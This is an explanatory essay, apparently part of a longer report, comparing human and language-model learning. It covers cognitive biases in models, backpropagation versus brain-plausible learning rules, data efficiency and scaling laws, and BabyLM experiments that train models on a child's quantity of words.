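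Models have similar trouble with long documents. The software company Chroma tested 18 models in *Context Rot* (2025) and found that they became less reliable as the amount of text grew, even on simple tasks. Passages that resembled the answer but were incorrect reduced reliability further. A model may therefore have a whole book available and still overlook a sentence in it. It can hold far more than the four chunks of human working memory, but comparing the two only by how much text fits overstates the model's ability.

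Models also show some of the classic human biases. In *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, Yang Chen and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 biases known from research on people's decisions, and found that the models showed nearly half of them. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on problems with a definite mathematical answer, but sometimes more biased on matters of preference.

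Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared language models with people on moral dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm caused by doing nothing to harm caused by acting. They also tended to answer "no" however a question was phrased, so reversing the wording could reverse their advice. The researchers suspect that training models to be chatbots is partly responsible.

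These results make it harder to blame human biases on neurons alone, since systems with no neurons have some of the same biases. It is unclear from the results where the biases come from. A model may have picked them up from human writing, or it may have arrived at similar shortcuts because it too has limited computation for each word. Famous test problems are also hard to interpret, because a model has probably read the taxi problem along with its solution. It may answer correctly from memory, so researchers have to change the story and the numbers to find out whether it can reason.

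All of these studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems, but newer models may still fail in the same way. Developers can train a model to ignore sentences about cats, but it's harder to be sure that no other sentence has the same effect. Copying a model adds to the risk because a million copies are likely to be misled by the same sentence, whereas the errors of many people making independent estimates partly cancel out.

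### From laboratory tasks to real work

Psychologists choose problems like the taxi accident because people get them wrong, much as vision scientists use optical illusions. Illusions can help show how sight works, but someone who studied only illusions would greatly overestimate how often people misjudge what they see. Similarly, we can't work out from a list of biases what share of everyday decisions are bad, or how much better a machine would do.

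Experiments also remove most of what makes people competent. Participants usually work alone for a few minutes on an unfamiliar problem, with no notes and no chance to learn from the result. An accountant who can hold only four things in mind keeps the rest in a ledger, and a pilot who might forget a step has a checklist and a co-pilot. Gross and colleagues note that laboratory studies of mind-wandering use mundane tasks to induce it, yet Killingsworth and Gilbert found more of it in daily life. One therefore can't assume that a laboratory figure is too high or too low.

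The same caution applies to machines. A model that ignores distractions in short arithmetic problems may still lose track of a month-long project, and a programmer who checks a model's work may get a lot of help from it even if it fails the kiwi problem.

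## Comparing the brain's learning rule with backpropagation

A slow and distractible brain could still be a very good learner. To learn from a mistake, a brain or an artificial network has to change some of its connections. AI developers use backpropagation to determine which ones. Nobody knows how the brain does it, and leading AI researchers disagree about which method is better.

### Which connections should change?

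*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) calls this the credit assignment problem and illustrates it with a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon when it sees a river. One day the bear smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because it has injured an ear. It should now expect to hear less but smell just as much.

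A three-layer network can represent this with an input unit for the sight of the river, a hidden unit, and two output units for sound and smell. Suppose the input is 1 and all three connections have a weight of 1. The hidden unit's activity is then 1, and the network predicts 1 for both sound and smell. The correct values were 0 for sound and 1 for smell.

The connection from the hidden unit to the sound unit clearly needs to be weaker. The right change to the connection from the input to the hidden unit is less obvious, because nobody has specified what the hidden unit should have done. One method is to change each weight slightly, run the network again and keep the change if the answer improves. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton considers using this method on a network that recognises birds. The network might have a billion connections,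 and each would need many tests.

Backpropagation calculates all the changes at once. It multiplies the error at each output by the weight of the connection leading there, and adds up the results to get the hidden unit's share of the error. Each weight then changes by

−η × (error at the receiving unit) × (activity of the sending unit)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The error is 1 for sound and 0 for smell, so the hidden unit's share is 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. With η = 0.2, the connection from the input and the connection to the sound unit both fall to 0.8. At the next river, the network predicts 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for sound, which is better. But it also predicts only 0.8 for smell, which had been right before. It would take several more visits to repair this.

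However, working backwards through a network with backpropagation takes only about twice as much calculation as running it forwards, no matter how many connections it has.

### Why a brain probably can't run it as written

*LightFF* (2024) lists four well-known problems with backpropagation, and all of them make it hard to see how neurons could use it.

- Weight transport. To find the hidden unit's share of the error, the program used the weight of the forward connection. A synapse carries signals one way, so a brain would need a second set of connections running backwards, with strengths that always matched the first.
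- Non-local updates. The change at one connection depends on errors several layers away, whereas a synapse has access mainly to the activity of the two cells it joins.
- Frozen activity. The program holds every unit's activity fixed while it sends the errors back. Neurons keep responding to the world.
- Update locking. No layer can learn until the signal has travelled to the output and back, so the whole network has to keep to one timetable.

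The weight transport problem may be the least serious, because deep networks can still learn useful things when errors travel back through fixed random connections. *A Backpropagation-Free Feedback-Hebbian Network for Continual Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes this method, called *feedback alignment*.

### Facts per connection

Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has spent much of his career trying to work out how the brain learns. By 2023 he suspected that machines had the better method. He estimated that the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a brain (Fortune, 2023). Yet he thought that OpenAI's GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. If it had at most a hundredth of the connections and knew at least a hundred times as many facts, it would hold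 at least 10,000 times as many facts per connection as a brain.

Language models clearly store far more facts than any individual, though nobody has counted the facts in either. This may be due to the amount of text they are trained on rather than to backpropagation. A large model is trained on roughly 100,000 times as many words as a person encounters by adulthood. If it stores a thousand times as many facts, it has learned about a hundredth as many facts per word. A person's brain connections also store things that a quiz wouldn't test, such as how to catch a ball or what a cousin's voice sounds like.

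In the 2026 interview Hinton said more cautiously that people and models are "solving slightly different problems". A person lives for two or three billion seconds and has more than 30,000 connections in the brain for each of them. DeepSeek's larger model, by contrast, learned from about 20 tokens per parameter, so it had to fit a great deal of experience into few connections. Hinton thinks backpropagation is extremely good at that. People need to learn as much as possible from each experience, and he considers this one reason to doubt that the brain uses backpropagation.

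His other argument concerns shared memory, one of the machine advantages on Bostrom's list. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) describes thousands of identical copies of a model, each learning from different data. Backpropagation produces a list of parameter changes for each copy. The training program can average these lists and apply the result to every copy, so each benefits from what the others have learned. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring. They have to explain things to each other in words. In the abstract of his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, Hinton estimates that digital copies share information millions of times more efficiently.

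This is a large advantage, but it comes from digital hardware. Developers could average the changes from any other learning rule in the same way, so it isn't evidence that backpropagation is better than the brain's rule. Keeping this advantage also means giving up some energy savings. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) argues that the biggest savings would come from letting the physics of a device do the computing, as a brain does. The learned connections would then suit only that device, and what it had learned would be lost when it broke.

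### Skill per example

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in November 2025. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He likened models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for only 100 hours and also does well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career.

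One explanation is that evolution gave people a head start. Sutskever finds this plausible for sight, hearing and movement. He recalls that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his life in his parents' house. But our ancestors did no algebra or programming, so if people also learn these quickly and reliably, he argues, they "might have just better machine learning, period".

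Sutskever accepts that models are better than the average person at mathematics and programming. His claim is about how they learned these skills, so it could hold even if a model outperformed every living mathematician. Hinton's comparison measures facts stored per connection, whereas Sutskever's measures skill gained per example. A learning rule could be excellent by one measure and poor by the other.

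Sutskever's argument has two weaknesses. Someone who takes up programming, like the teenager learning to drive, has years of earlier experience to draw on. And people invented mathematics and programming languages, presumably in forms that human minds find learnable, so these subjects can suit very old abilities even though they are recent.

Byrnes has suggested a fairer comparison, with a general-purpose learning program that spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then gets 30 hours of driving practice. He argues that if any existing program could learn to drive that way, companies would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what they actually did. Another participant in the discussion replied that such a system might be too big for a car's computer. That could explain why no company sells one, but Byrnes doubts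 that it explains why nobody has demonstrated one.

Sutskever regards people as proof that a machine could learn as well as they do. He says in the interview that he has opinions about the principle behind this learning, but that circumstances make them hard to discuss in detail. Outsiders therefore have little to assess. He also says neurons may do more computing than we think, which could be an obstacle.

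### Learning rules that a brain could use

Researchers have proposed many rules that avoid some of backpropagation's biological problems. *Equilibrium Propagation* (2016) introduced one for networks that settle into a state of low "energy", much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The network settles once with only the input present. Then something nudges the outputs slightly towards the right answer, and the network settles again. If a connection joins units i and j, its weight changes in proportion to

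(aᵢ′ aⱼ′ − aᵢ aⱼ) / β

where a is a unit's activity before the nudge, a′ is its activity after the nudge, and β is the strength of the nudge. A synapse could plausibly manage this, because it depends only on the two cells it joins. For very small nudges the rule reduces the error in the same way as backpropagation. But it still needs two separate phases.

*Predictive coding* gives the network extra units that compute the difference between predicted and actual activity at each layer. The network settles until these differences are as small as possible, and each connection then adjusts to reduce the remaining differences nearby. *Target propagation* sends back a desired level of activity for each layer instead of an error.

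So far these rules have mostly matched backpropagation at best. *Energy-based learning algorithms for analog computing* (2023) compared seven rules related to equilibrium propagation and reduced the error rate on an image-recognition task to 9.7%, from 11.4% in earlier work. That is respectable, but the most ambitious of the earlier simulations it describes used pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels. Target propagation has scaled less well. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that it did well on handwritten digits but much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. Later versions have narrowed the gap on small images.

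A more recent model, described in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. It simulates a cortex in which one population of cells represents things and another signals errors. Experiments have found cells that seem to signal errors in people, monkeys, mice and birds. The model learns continuously, without separate phases, and its wiring follows measurements of the macaque visual cortex. Max and colleagues report that it learns across many brain areas about as well as an ordinary artificial network, whereas rival models that compute errors in the branches of neurons failed with more than two areas. The tasks included classifying digits and balancing a pole on a moving cart, which are much simpler than the tasks language models perform.

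Hinton wrote in 2023 that backpropagation scales much better than any rule yet found for analogue hardware, and these results don't overturn that. But the results are weak evidence about the brain's own rule, which may be one that nobody has tried. The comparisons were also run on digital chips, which suit backpropagation. A network that has to settle into a stable state before each weight update is slow to simulate digitally, but a physical device might settle almost immediately.

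### Prospective configuration

Song and colleagues make the strongest experimental case that a brain-like rule can do better than backpropagation. In backpropagation, the weights change first and the network's activity changes as a result. In what they call prospective configuration, the activity first changes to a pattern that would give the right answer, and the weights then change to make that pattern more likely.

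The bear's network shows the difference. Fix the outputs at their correct values, 0 for sound and 1 for smell, and let the hidden unit's activity h settle where the total mismatch is smallest:

½(h − 1)² + ½(0 − h)² + ½(1 − h)²

The first term compares h with what the sight of the river predicts, and the other two compare each output with what h predicts. The minimum is at h = 2/3. At this value the hidden unit predicts too little smell, so the connection to the smell unit gets stronger while the other two get weaker. With η = 0.5, the next predictions are 0.65 for sound and 0.93 for smell. Backpropagation improved the sound prediction by almost the same amount but lowered the smell prediction to 0.80.

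To measure such side effects, Song and colleagues compare the direction the outputs should have moved with the direction they did move. The cosine of the angle between the two is 1 if learning has no side effects. In the made-up example, it is about 0.87 for backpropagation and 0.98 for prospective configuration. In their simulations, the cosine for backpropagation fell as networks got deeper, because changes in one layer interfered with changes in another, while the cosine for prospective configuration stayed much higher. A 15-layer network also learned to classify images faster with prospective configuration, even with the best learning rate chosen for each method.

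Prospective configuration reportedly has an advantage over backpropagation in several other situations that animals face, including learning from few examples, learning several tasks in turn and coping with a changing environment. It also reproduced patterns that backpropagation did not explain in experiments on people and rats, including studies of movement and fear.

However, the main simulations used predictive coding networks that were tiny compared with modern AI models. Some of the comparisons also favor prospective configuration because the network updates its weights after every experience. Animals have to learn like that, but developers normally average the changes over a large batch of examples, which makes backpropagation much steadier. If the brain does use prospective configuration, the results support the idea that its rule is better when data are scarce and learning never stops,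 but they don't show that developers with trillions of tokens should switch from backpropagation.

Max and colleagues think the brain approximates backpropagation, which Song and colleagues deny. Much of the disagreement is about how strongly an error changes the activity of neurons before their synapses change. In Max and colleagues' model, learning matches backpropagation when errors affect activity only slightly. Song and colleagues consider that condition unnatural, and point out that activity changes quickly in several parts of the cortex when an animal receives juice it was expecting. Recordings from living brains during learning could help settle this.

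Even if the brain has a better learning rule than backpropagation, something else may protect its old memories. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues write in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that attempts to make language models learn continually have damaged what the models learned in their initial training, whereas people update their memories during sleep with little harm to older ones. Developers can imitate this process by mixing old examples with new ones. They can also protect important parameters from change or add new units for new tasks. Most of these methods still use backpropagation.

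### Inborn rewards

The brain might also learn quickly because of its objectives. In a 2016 paper, Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that evolution gave different parts of the brain different objectives, some of which change as a child develops. An inborn reward function, which scores what happens to a learner, could direct learning to useful things long before the learner understands them. For example, a newborn that finds crude face-like patterns rewarding will spend a lot of time looking at faces, and can then learn to tell people apart and follow their gaze.

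A genome has limited room for knowledge, but it could hold many short instructions of this kind. The proposal is also compatible with almost any learning rule, including backpropagation.

Sutskever makes the related suggestion that emotions may give people something like a *value function*, which estimates how well a task is going before it ends. Developers often train a model by letting it work through a long task and scoring only the result. With a value function, a chess player who loses a piece can learn from the mistake without finishing the game. Sutskever recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and could still solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions.

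If Sutskever is right about emotions, his argument from mathematics is weaker, because an inherited sense of whether one is making progress would help with algebra as well as hunting. Evolution may therefore have prepared people for new subjects.

There is good evidence that people have inborn drives, and that brain damage can impair decisions while leaving other abilities intact. But it is still conjecture that inborn rewards explain much of people's data efficiency. Sutskever himself says that a model could learn anything without a value function, though more slowly.

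### Very large networks and little data

Gwern (2024) suggests in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that the brain's advantage comes from its size and how it trains. He is struck that language models can memorise whole pages after seeing them once but still make baffling mistakes, while people forget nearly everything they read but understand it better. Like Richards and Frankland, he suspects that memorising too much hinders understanding. Once a network has a set of tricks that fits its data, training does little to push it towards the simpler principle behind them.

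Small networks sometimes do find the principle eventually. In experiments on *grokking*, a network learning a simple kind of arithmetic first memorises the examples and fails on new ones, but with enough further training it can start to get the new ones right. Gwern proposes to induce grokking deliberately by training an enormous network with a high learning rate, so that large adjustments keep moving it away from solutions that depend on memorising. The network might have 100 trillion parameters, about as many as a brain has synapses, and learn from only about 100 million carefully chosen words. He expects it to perform badly for a long time and remember little of what it reads, much like a child, before it begins to generalise well.

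One pass through those words would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP, using the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token. DeepSeek's main training stage used enough compute for about 160 such passes. The amount of arithmetic is therefore feasible, though it would be hard to fit so large a network into memory and keep its training stable.

Experiments support some parts of the idea. Researchers have observed grokking in small networks, and larger models learn more from each example than smaller ones. But Gwern says there is essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion parameters trained this way, and he rates his own proposal "unlikely". He suggests first testing it on a small scale, by checking whether it makes models improve faster on the hardest arithmetic problems or makes image classifiers harder to fool.

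Byrnes accepts that the story is coherent but doesn't believe it. He argues that the brain's circuits look nothing like the layers of a language model, and that people keep learning throughout their lives. The usual scaling laws also suggest that making a model larger would reduce the data it needs by far too little. Gwern replies that those laws describe ordinary training and wouldn't apply to his method. That is reasonable, but it means that only an experiment could show whether he is right. If he is, the brain's 100 trillion synapses are what allow it to learn from so little data, and Hinton's count of facts per connection makes the brain look wasteful because it has so many of them.

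## How much language children and models need

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutskever about human learning, has tried to measure the human advantage by counting words. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* he estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that gives

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words by the age of 18

Patel rounds this to 200 million tokens, ignoring the small difference between words and tokens. He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the person's total, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. Patel calls the gap "close to a million fold", but a millionfold gap would require 200 trillion tokens.

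Oh and Linzen estimate in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) that a typical English-speaking child encounters no more than 100 million words by age 12. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025), a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At Patel's rate of about 12 million words a year, that is roughly a trillion words, and DeepSeek's larger model was trained on about thirty times as much. Children differ a great deal in how much talk they hear, but a factor of two or three is small compared with a factor of 50,000.

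However, these ratios compare how much language the two learners received, not how much they needed to reach the same level. A model trained on 33 trillion tokens has learned contract law, several programming languages and dozens of human languages. Current models are better than people at predicting the next word, partly because they have learned so many facts, as Oh and Linzen point out. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model is likely to predict Tupelo, which many readers have never learned or have forgotten. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better were also better at predicting which words slow readers down. Since then the relationship has reversed, because models now easily predict many words that people don't. Companies therefore use far more text than a model would need to match a person at predicting the next word.

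### Did evolution do the training?

A common objection to the word count is that people start with the benefit of evolution, which amounts to billions of years of training. Patel replies that the genome is too small to store the results. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can be any of four letters and so holds two bits:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes

Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes uses one byte per letter, four times as much as necessary. DeepSeek's larger model would take up 1.6 terabytes at one byte per parameter, about 2,000 times the size of the genome. Even if the entire genome described the brain's synapses and nothing else, it would have only one bit for every 17,000 of them.

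So people can't inherit anything like a trained model's list of parameters, but they could inherit a good way of learning. Patel thinks evolution found something like the settings and objectives of the training process, which is similar to Marblestone and his colleagues' proposal that some rewards are inborn. If he is right, evolution's contribution is small enough for a developer to copy, provided somebody works out what it is.

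Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, tested whether a model learns language faster if it first learns another kind of structure. They trained small models first on piano music, artificial grammars, protein sequences or cellular automata (rows of cells that change step by step according to a simple rule about their neighbours), and then on English, Dutch and Chinese. The best of these models needed about 60% as many tokens, counting the non-language ones, to predict text as well as a model that started from random parameters. But these models did no better on tests of grammar and comprehension, and models that started with English Wikipedia learned to predict the text much faster than any of them.

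A 40% saving is useful to a developer but tiny next to a 50,000-fold gap. Music and cellular automata may be the wrong preparation. Evolution had far longer to search, and could change the learner's wiring and rewards as well as its starting point.

Patel also has a reply that doesn't depend on the size of the genome. Even if evolution did for people what initial training on trillions of tokens does for a model, the trained model still needs a great deal of data to learn each new skill. He describes companies that hire hundreds of experts per skill to write worked examples and marking schemes, including specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. An educated programmer can learn another programming language without a hundred professors. In one common training method, the model attempts the same task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook exercise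 once or twice.

This comparison is fairer because both learners have had a long preparation, but in-context learning complicates it. A large model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the manual once, which is about as data-efficient as a person could be. However, it normally can't retain what it learned once the manual is no longer in its context. The expert examples are for skills that must be stored in the model's parameters and work reliably for millions of users, and Patel's argument is hard to answer for those skills.

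### What children see

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch, and none of this appears in a count of words. Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old's eyes have already delivered more than fifty times as much data as the text used to train a large model. He assumed that each fibre of the optic nerve carries 10 bytes a second. Recordings from guinea pigs suggest an average closer to 10 bits, an eighth as much. With that figure, a million fibres and about 200 million waking seconds by the age of 12, one eye delivers

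1,000,000 × 10 × 200,000,000 = 2 × 10¹⁵ bits

The other eye sees nearly the same scene, so a reasonable guess is that it adds a fifth, for a total of 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. For the text, we can use Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter and assume four letters per token. The 33 trillion tokens in the main stage of DeepSeek's training then contain

33 trillion × 4 = 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bits

On this count the child has had about 18 times as much data as the model, and people no longer look data-efficient at all.

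Patel estimates that all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood is worth tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, far fewer than the 600 trillion by the age of 12 that the retina calculation implies at four bits per token. The estimates differ mostly because they count different amounts of the signal as data for learning. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives about 600 million bits from each eye and learns next to nothing. If we count only the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister believe people can act on, the first 12 years of life contain 2 billion bits, or about 500 million tokens.

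Evidence from people who lack a sense is more useful than any of these totals. Patel notes that people born blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Vision accounts for nearly all of the bits in the calculation above, so people born blind develop normally on a small fraction of that total. This is strong evidence that the quantity of visual input isn't what makes people capable. It is weaker evidence about the senses in general, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around and learns what happens when a cup falls. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words, but he cites no measurement of how much signing they see.

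A full comparison would also have to include the pictures and video that many models now train on.

### Would a bigger model need less text?

The brain may learn from little data partly because it is so large. It has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel guesses that leading models have around 5 trillion parameters. Larger models do learn more from each token. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained hundreds of models of different sizes and fitted a scaling law to the results, which they used to design a model called Chinchilla:

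L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A/Nᵃ is the error added by the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the error added by limited data. The researchers estimated E, A, B, a and b from their experiments.

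Patel's argument starts from a model that is compute-optimal, which means that its developer has divided a fixed amount of compute between size and data in the best possible way. Compute is proportional to N × D, so making the model 1% larger means giving up about 1% of the data. At the best division, a small change in either direction makes no difference to the error, which requires

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

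The error due to size is therefore b/a times the error due to data, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ. Now suppose the model has unlimited parameters. The error due to size disappears, so the error due to data can rise to the old total without making the model any worse. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that this requires, then

B/D′ᵇ = (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at 0.34 and b at 0.28, which makes the saving a factor of about 8.5. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found a mistake in the fit and corrected the values to about 0.35 and 0.37, which lowers the factor to about 7. Patel rounds the result to 10. Even an infinitely large model could therefore reduce the data needed by only about one order of magnitude, while the gap between people and models is closer to five.

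The saving would be greater for today's leading models, because they aren't compute-optimal. *pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Patel's own website, notes that developers give models up to 100 times the optimal amount of data for their size, since a smaller model is cheaper to run. By the corrected values, the error due to size is about 1.05 times the error due to data at the optimum. A hundred times as much data divides the error due to data by 100^0.366, or about 5.4, so the error due to size is then about 5.7 times as large, and unlimited size would save a factor of

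(1 + 5.7)^(1/0.366) ≈ 180

That is a lot more than 10, but it leaves a gap of a factor of about 300, even starting from the lower ratio of 50,000.

The formula also probably does not hold so far from the experiments behind it. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of up to about 16 billion parameters, mostly on text that each model saw only once, and the formula has no term for repeated text. A network with 100 trillion parameters trained on 200 million words would have 500,000 parameters for every word. With ordinary training, it would probably memorise the text long before it could generalise much from it. Gwern's proposal for very large networks relies on a different kind of training to prevent this.

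Another difficulty is that the calculation holds the model's prediction error fixed. People can't predict text as well as a leading model, so they have never reached that level of error with any amount of data. The formula gives the amount of text a model could do without and still predict equally well, but not how little text it would need to match the abilities of an educated person. Patel concludes that humans are on "a different scaling curve altogether". That is probably right if the alternative is today's training methods with more parameters, but the difference could lie in the learning rule, the inborn objectives or something else.

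### Giving a model a child's ration of words

The most direct way to compare children and language models is to train a model on about as many words as a child hears. Researchers have done this since 2023 in BabyLM, a yearly competition that limits training data to 10 million or 100 million words. The 2026 round added a competition in English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

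The organisers supply a corpus, though entrants may assemble their own. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources of that year's 100-million-word version: 29 million words from transcripts of conversations with children, 26 million from children's books, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from a simplified version of Wikipedia, and the rest from other dialogue. In the early rounds, teams could train on the same text as often as they liked, which gave an advantage to those with enough computing power to repeat it many times. Since 2025, teams may train a model on its corpus no more than ten times. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* gives the limits as 100 million words of total exposure for the smaller corpus and a billion for the larger one.

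The main test of grammar, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The keys on the table are rusty" and "The keys on the table is rusty". A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the results so far. The best model, GPT-BERT, learns both by predicting the next word and by filling in words hidden within a sentence. It scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual adults score about 90%, and pooling the answers of 20 adults raises this to 96%.

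A model trained on about as many words as a child hears therefore comes quite close to one adult on this test. However, its training gave it some advantages over a child. Only about a tenth of the winning version's text was speech addressed to children, and much of the rest was educational material from the web or textbook-style prose written by another language model. The training also repeated all the text several times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children process grammar much as adults do by age five, after about 50 million words.

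The models do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists consider most revealing. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front, even though "is" comes earlier. Children learn to follow the structure of the sentence instead of the order of the words. In the studies Bazin and colleagues review, models trained on up to 100 million words hardly did better than chance on such questions, and more text within that limit didn't help.

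Their knowledge of the world is poor too. In one test, a model has to choose which of two statements makes sense in a given situation, so guessing would score about 50%. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a score of 59.5% for a model trained on 100 million words, the highest on the public leaderboard at the time. In another test, a model reads a description of objects going into and out of numbered boxes and has to choose what is in one of them from five possible answers. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) lists a score of 19.1%, about the same as guessing, for the organisers' own basic model, which was trained on 10 million words.

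These small models can't do much in-context learning either. Charpentier and colleagues had hoped to test them by giving them instructions, but found that they had been trained on too little text to pick up a task that way. They cite research suggesting that the necessary circuits form only after a network has been trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Children can learn the rules of a new game from a short explanation after hearing a small fraction of that much language. In-context learning is what makes large models look most like people when they learn something new, but so far it has depended on a great deal of data.

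### Slow progress since 2024

GPT-BERT won the 2024 competition, and no later model trained on 100 million words has clearly improved on it. In 2025 the best new entry in that category averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while the strongest version of GPT-BERT scored 63.0. In the 10-million-word category, the 2025 winner scored 58.3, one point more than GPT-BERT. Many teams tried presenting simple text before difficult text, as parents and schools do, but Charpentier and colleagues found that changing the network or its training objective worked better.

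Results from 2026 are similar, although differences in data and scoring make them hard to compare with older ones. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) reports 76.6% on BLiMP for its model, within the range of 74.6% to 79.3% for three versions of GPT-BERT scored the same way. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score in the multilingual competition was 80.8% as of May. The paper's French model scored 86% on a comparable test in Quebec French.

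Children presumably benefit from something the competition leaves out. It may be the kind of language they hear, since adults speak to small children in short, repetitive sentences about things in view. But Bazin and colleagues found no consistent difference between models trained on speech to children and models trained on Wikipedia, and they conclude that models and children learn in different ways. Another possibility is that speech to children helps only a learner who can also see what the speaker is pointing at, which a transcript doesn't show.

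In August 2026, several headlines said that babies still learn language better than AI. One of these articles, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), draws on interviews in MIT Technology Review, not a new experiment. The psychologist Michael Frank, who co-wrote *Baby Scale*, told the magazine that toddlers start producing sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, but that training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 30 million words yields "a nonsense generator". This fits the BabyLM results, because a model can learn to prefer grammatical sentences from that much text and still generate nonsense.

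### One child's recordings

Some researchers have trained models on what a particular child heard. An early attempt used video from a camera on a baby's head and transcripts of about 250,000 words spoken nearby. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage* describes how a generic neural network, with no built-in knowledge of language, learned from this data to connect words with what the video showed.

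*The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) uses far more complete recordings. The researchers put cameras and microphones in fifteen American homes and recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day over roughly the first 1,000 days of each child's life. Parents also reported every month which words their child understood or said. For the eight children studied so far, the recordings contain between 6 million and 27 million words per child. These counts are direct evidence that Frank's range is about right, and that the amount of speech around children of the same age can differ by a factor of four.

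The team then trained a separate copy of the same program on each child's recordings, in the order the child heard them. The program started with random parameters. It first learned to divide speech into sound units 20 milliseconds long, and then to predict which unit would come next. When it could reliably predict a sequence of units, it added the sequence to a dictionary. At the end of each simulated day it replayed some speech from earlier days, favouring recent ones, as the brain seems to do during sleep. Its units came to match the sounds of English, and its dictionary grew to thousands of words at about the same pace as the child's vocabulary.

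This is good evidence that one household's talk contains enough structure for a general learning method to find sounds and words, with no inherited knowledge of either. But the program had an easier task than the child. The researchers replaced the noisy recordings with clean computer-generated speech. They also used three adjustable settings, including the amount of replay, to explain the differences between children, so some of the agreement may come from choosing the right settings. Most importantly, they counted a word as learned when the program could predict its sounds, while the parents reported whether their child understood it. The results don't cover grammar, which is where the BabyLM models have the most trouble.

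### More computing instead of more text

Most developers have had little reason to use less data, because web text was plentiful and adding more was easier than getting more out of the same text. A developer with little text but plenty of computing power would train models differently, so the word counts that Patel uses may exaggerate how much data language models need.

The simplest option is to reread the same text. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on the same amount of new text, but further repetition helps less. A more elaborate option is to have a model write variations on its training text. Zitong Yang and colleagues (2025) searched a corpus for pairs of related documents, trained a model to produce one from the other, and used its output as additional training text. On question-answering tests,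 this gave up to 60% of the improvement they got from 20 times as much original text. People may do something similar when they go over a conversation in their heads.

A third approach sends each token through the same layers several times, which adds calculation without adding parameters. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats BabyLM as a natural test of such methods, because the rules limit the amount of training text but not the amount of calculation. So far, these methods seem to save parameters more than data. The model in *Looped GPT-BERT* scored 71.2% on BLiMP with 12 million parameters, while an ordinary version of GPT-BERT scored 71.7% with 31 million. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between compute and performance across the 2025 entries trained on text alone.

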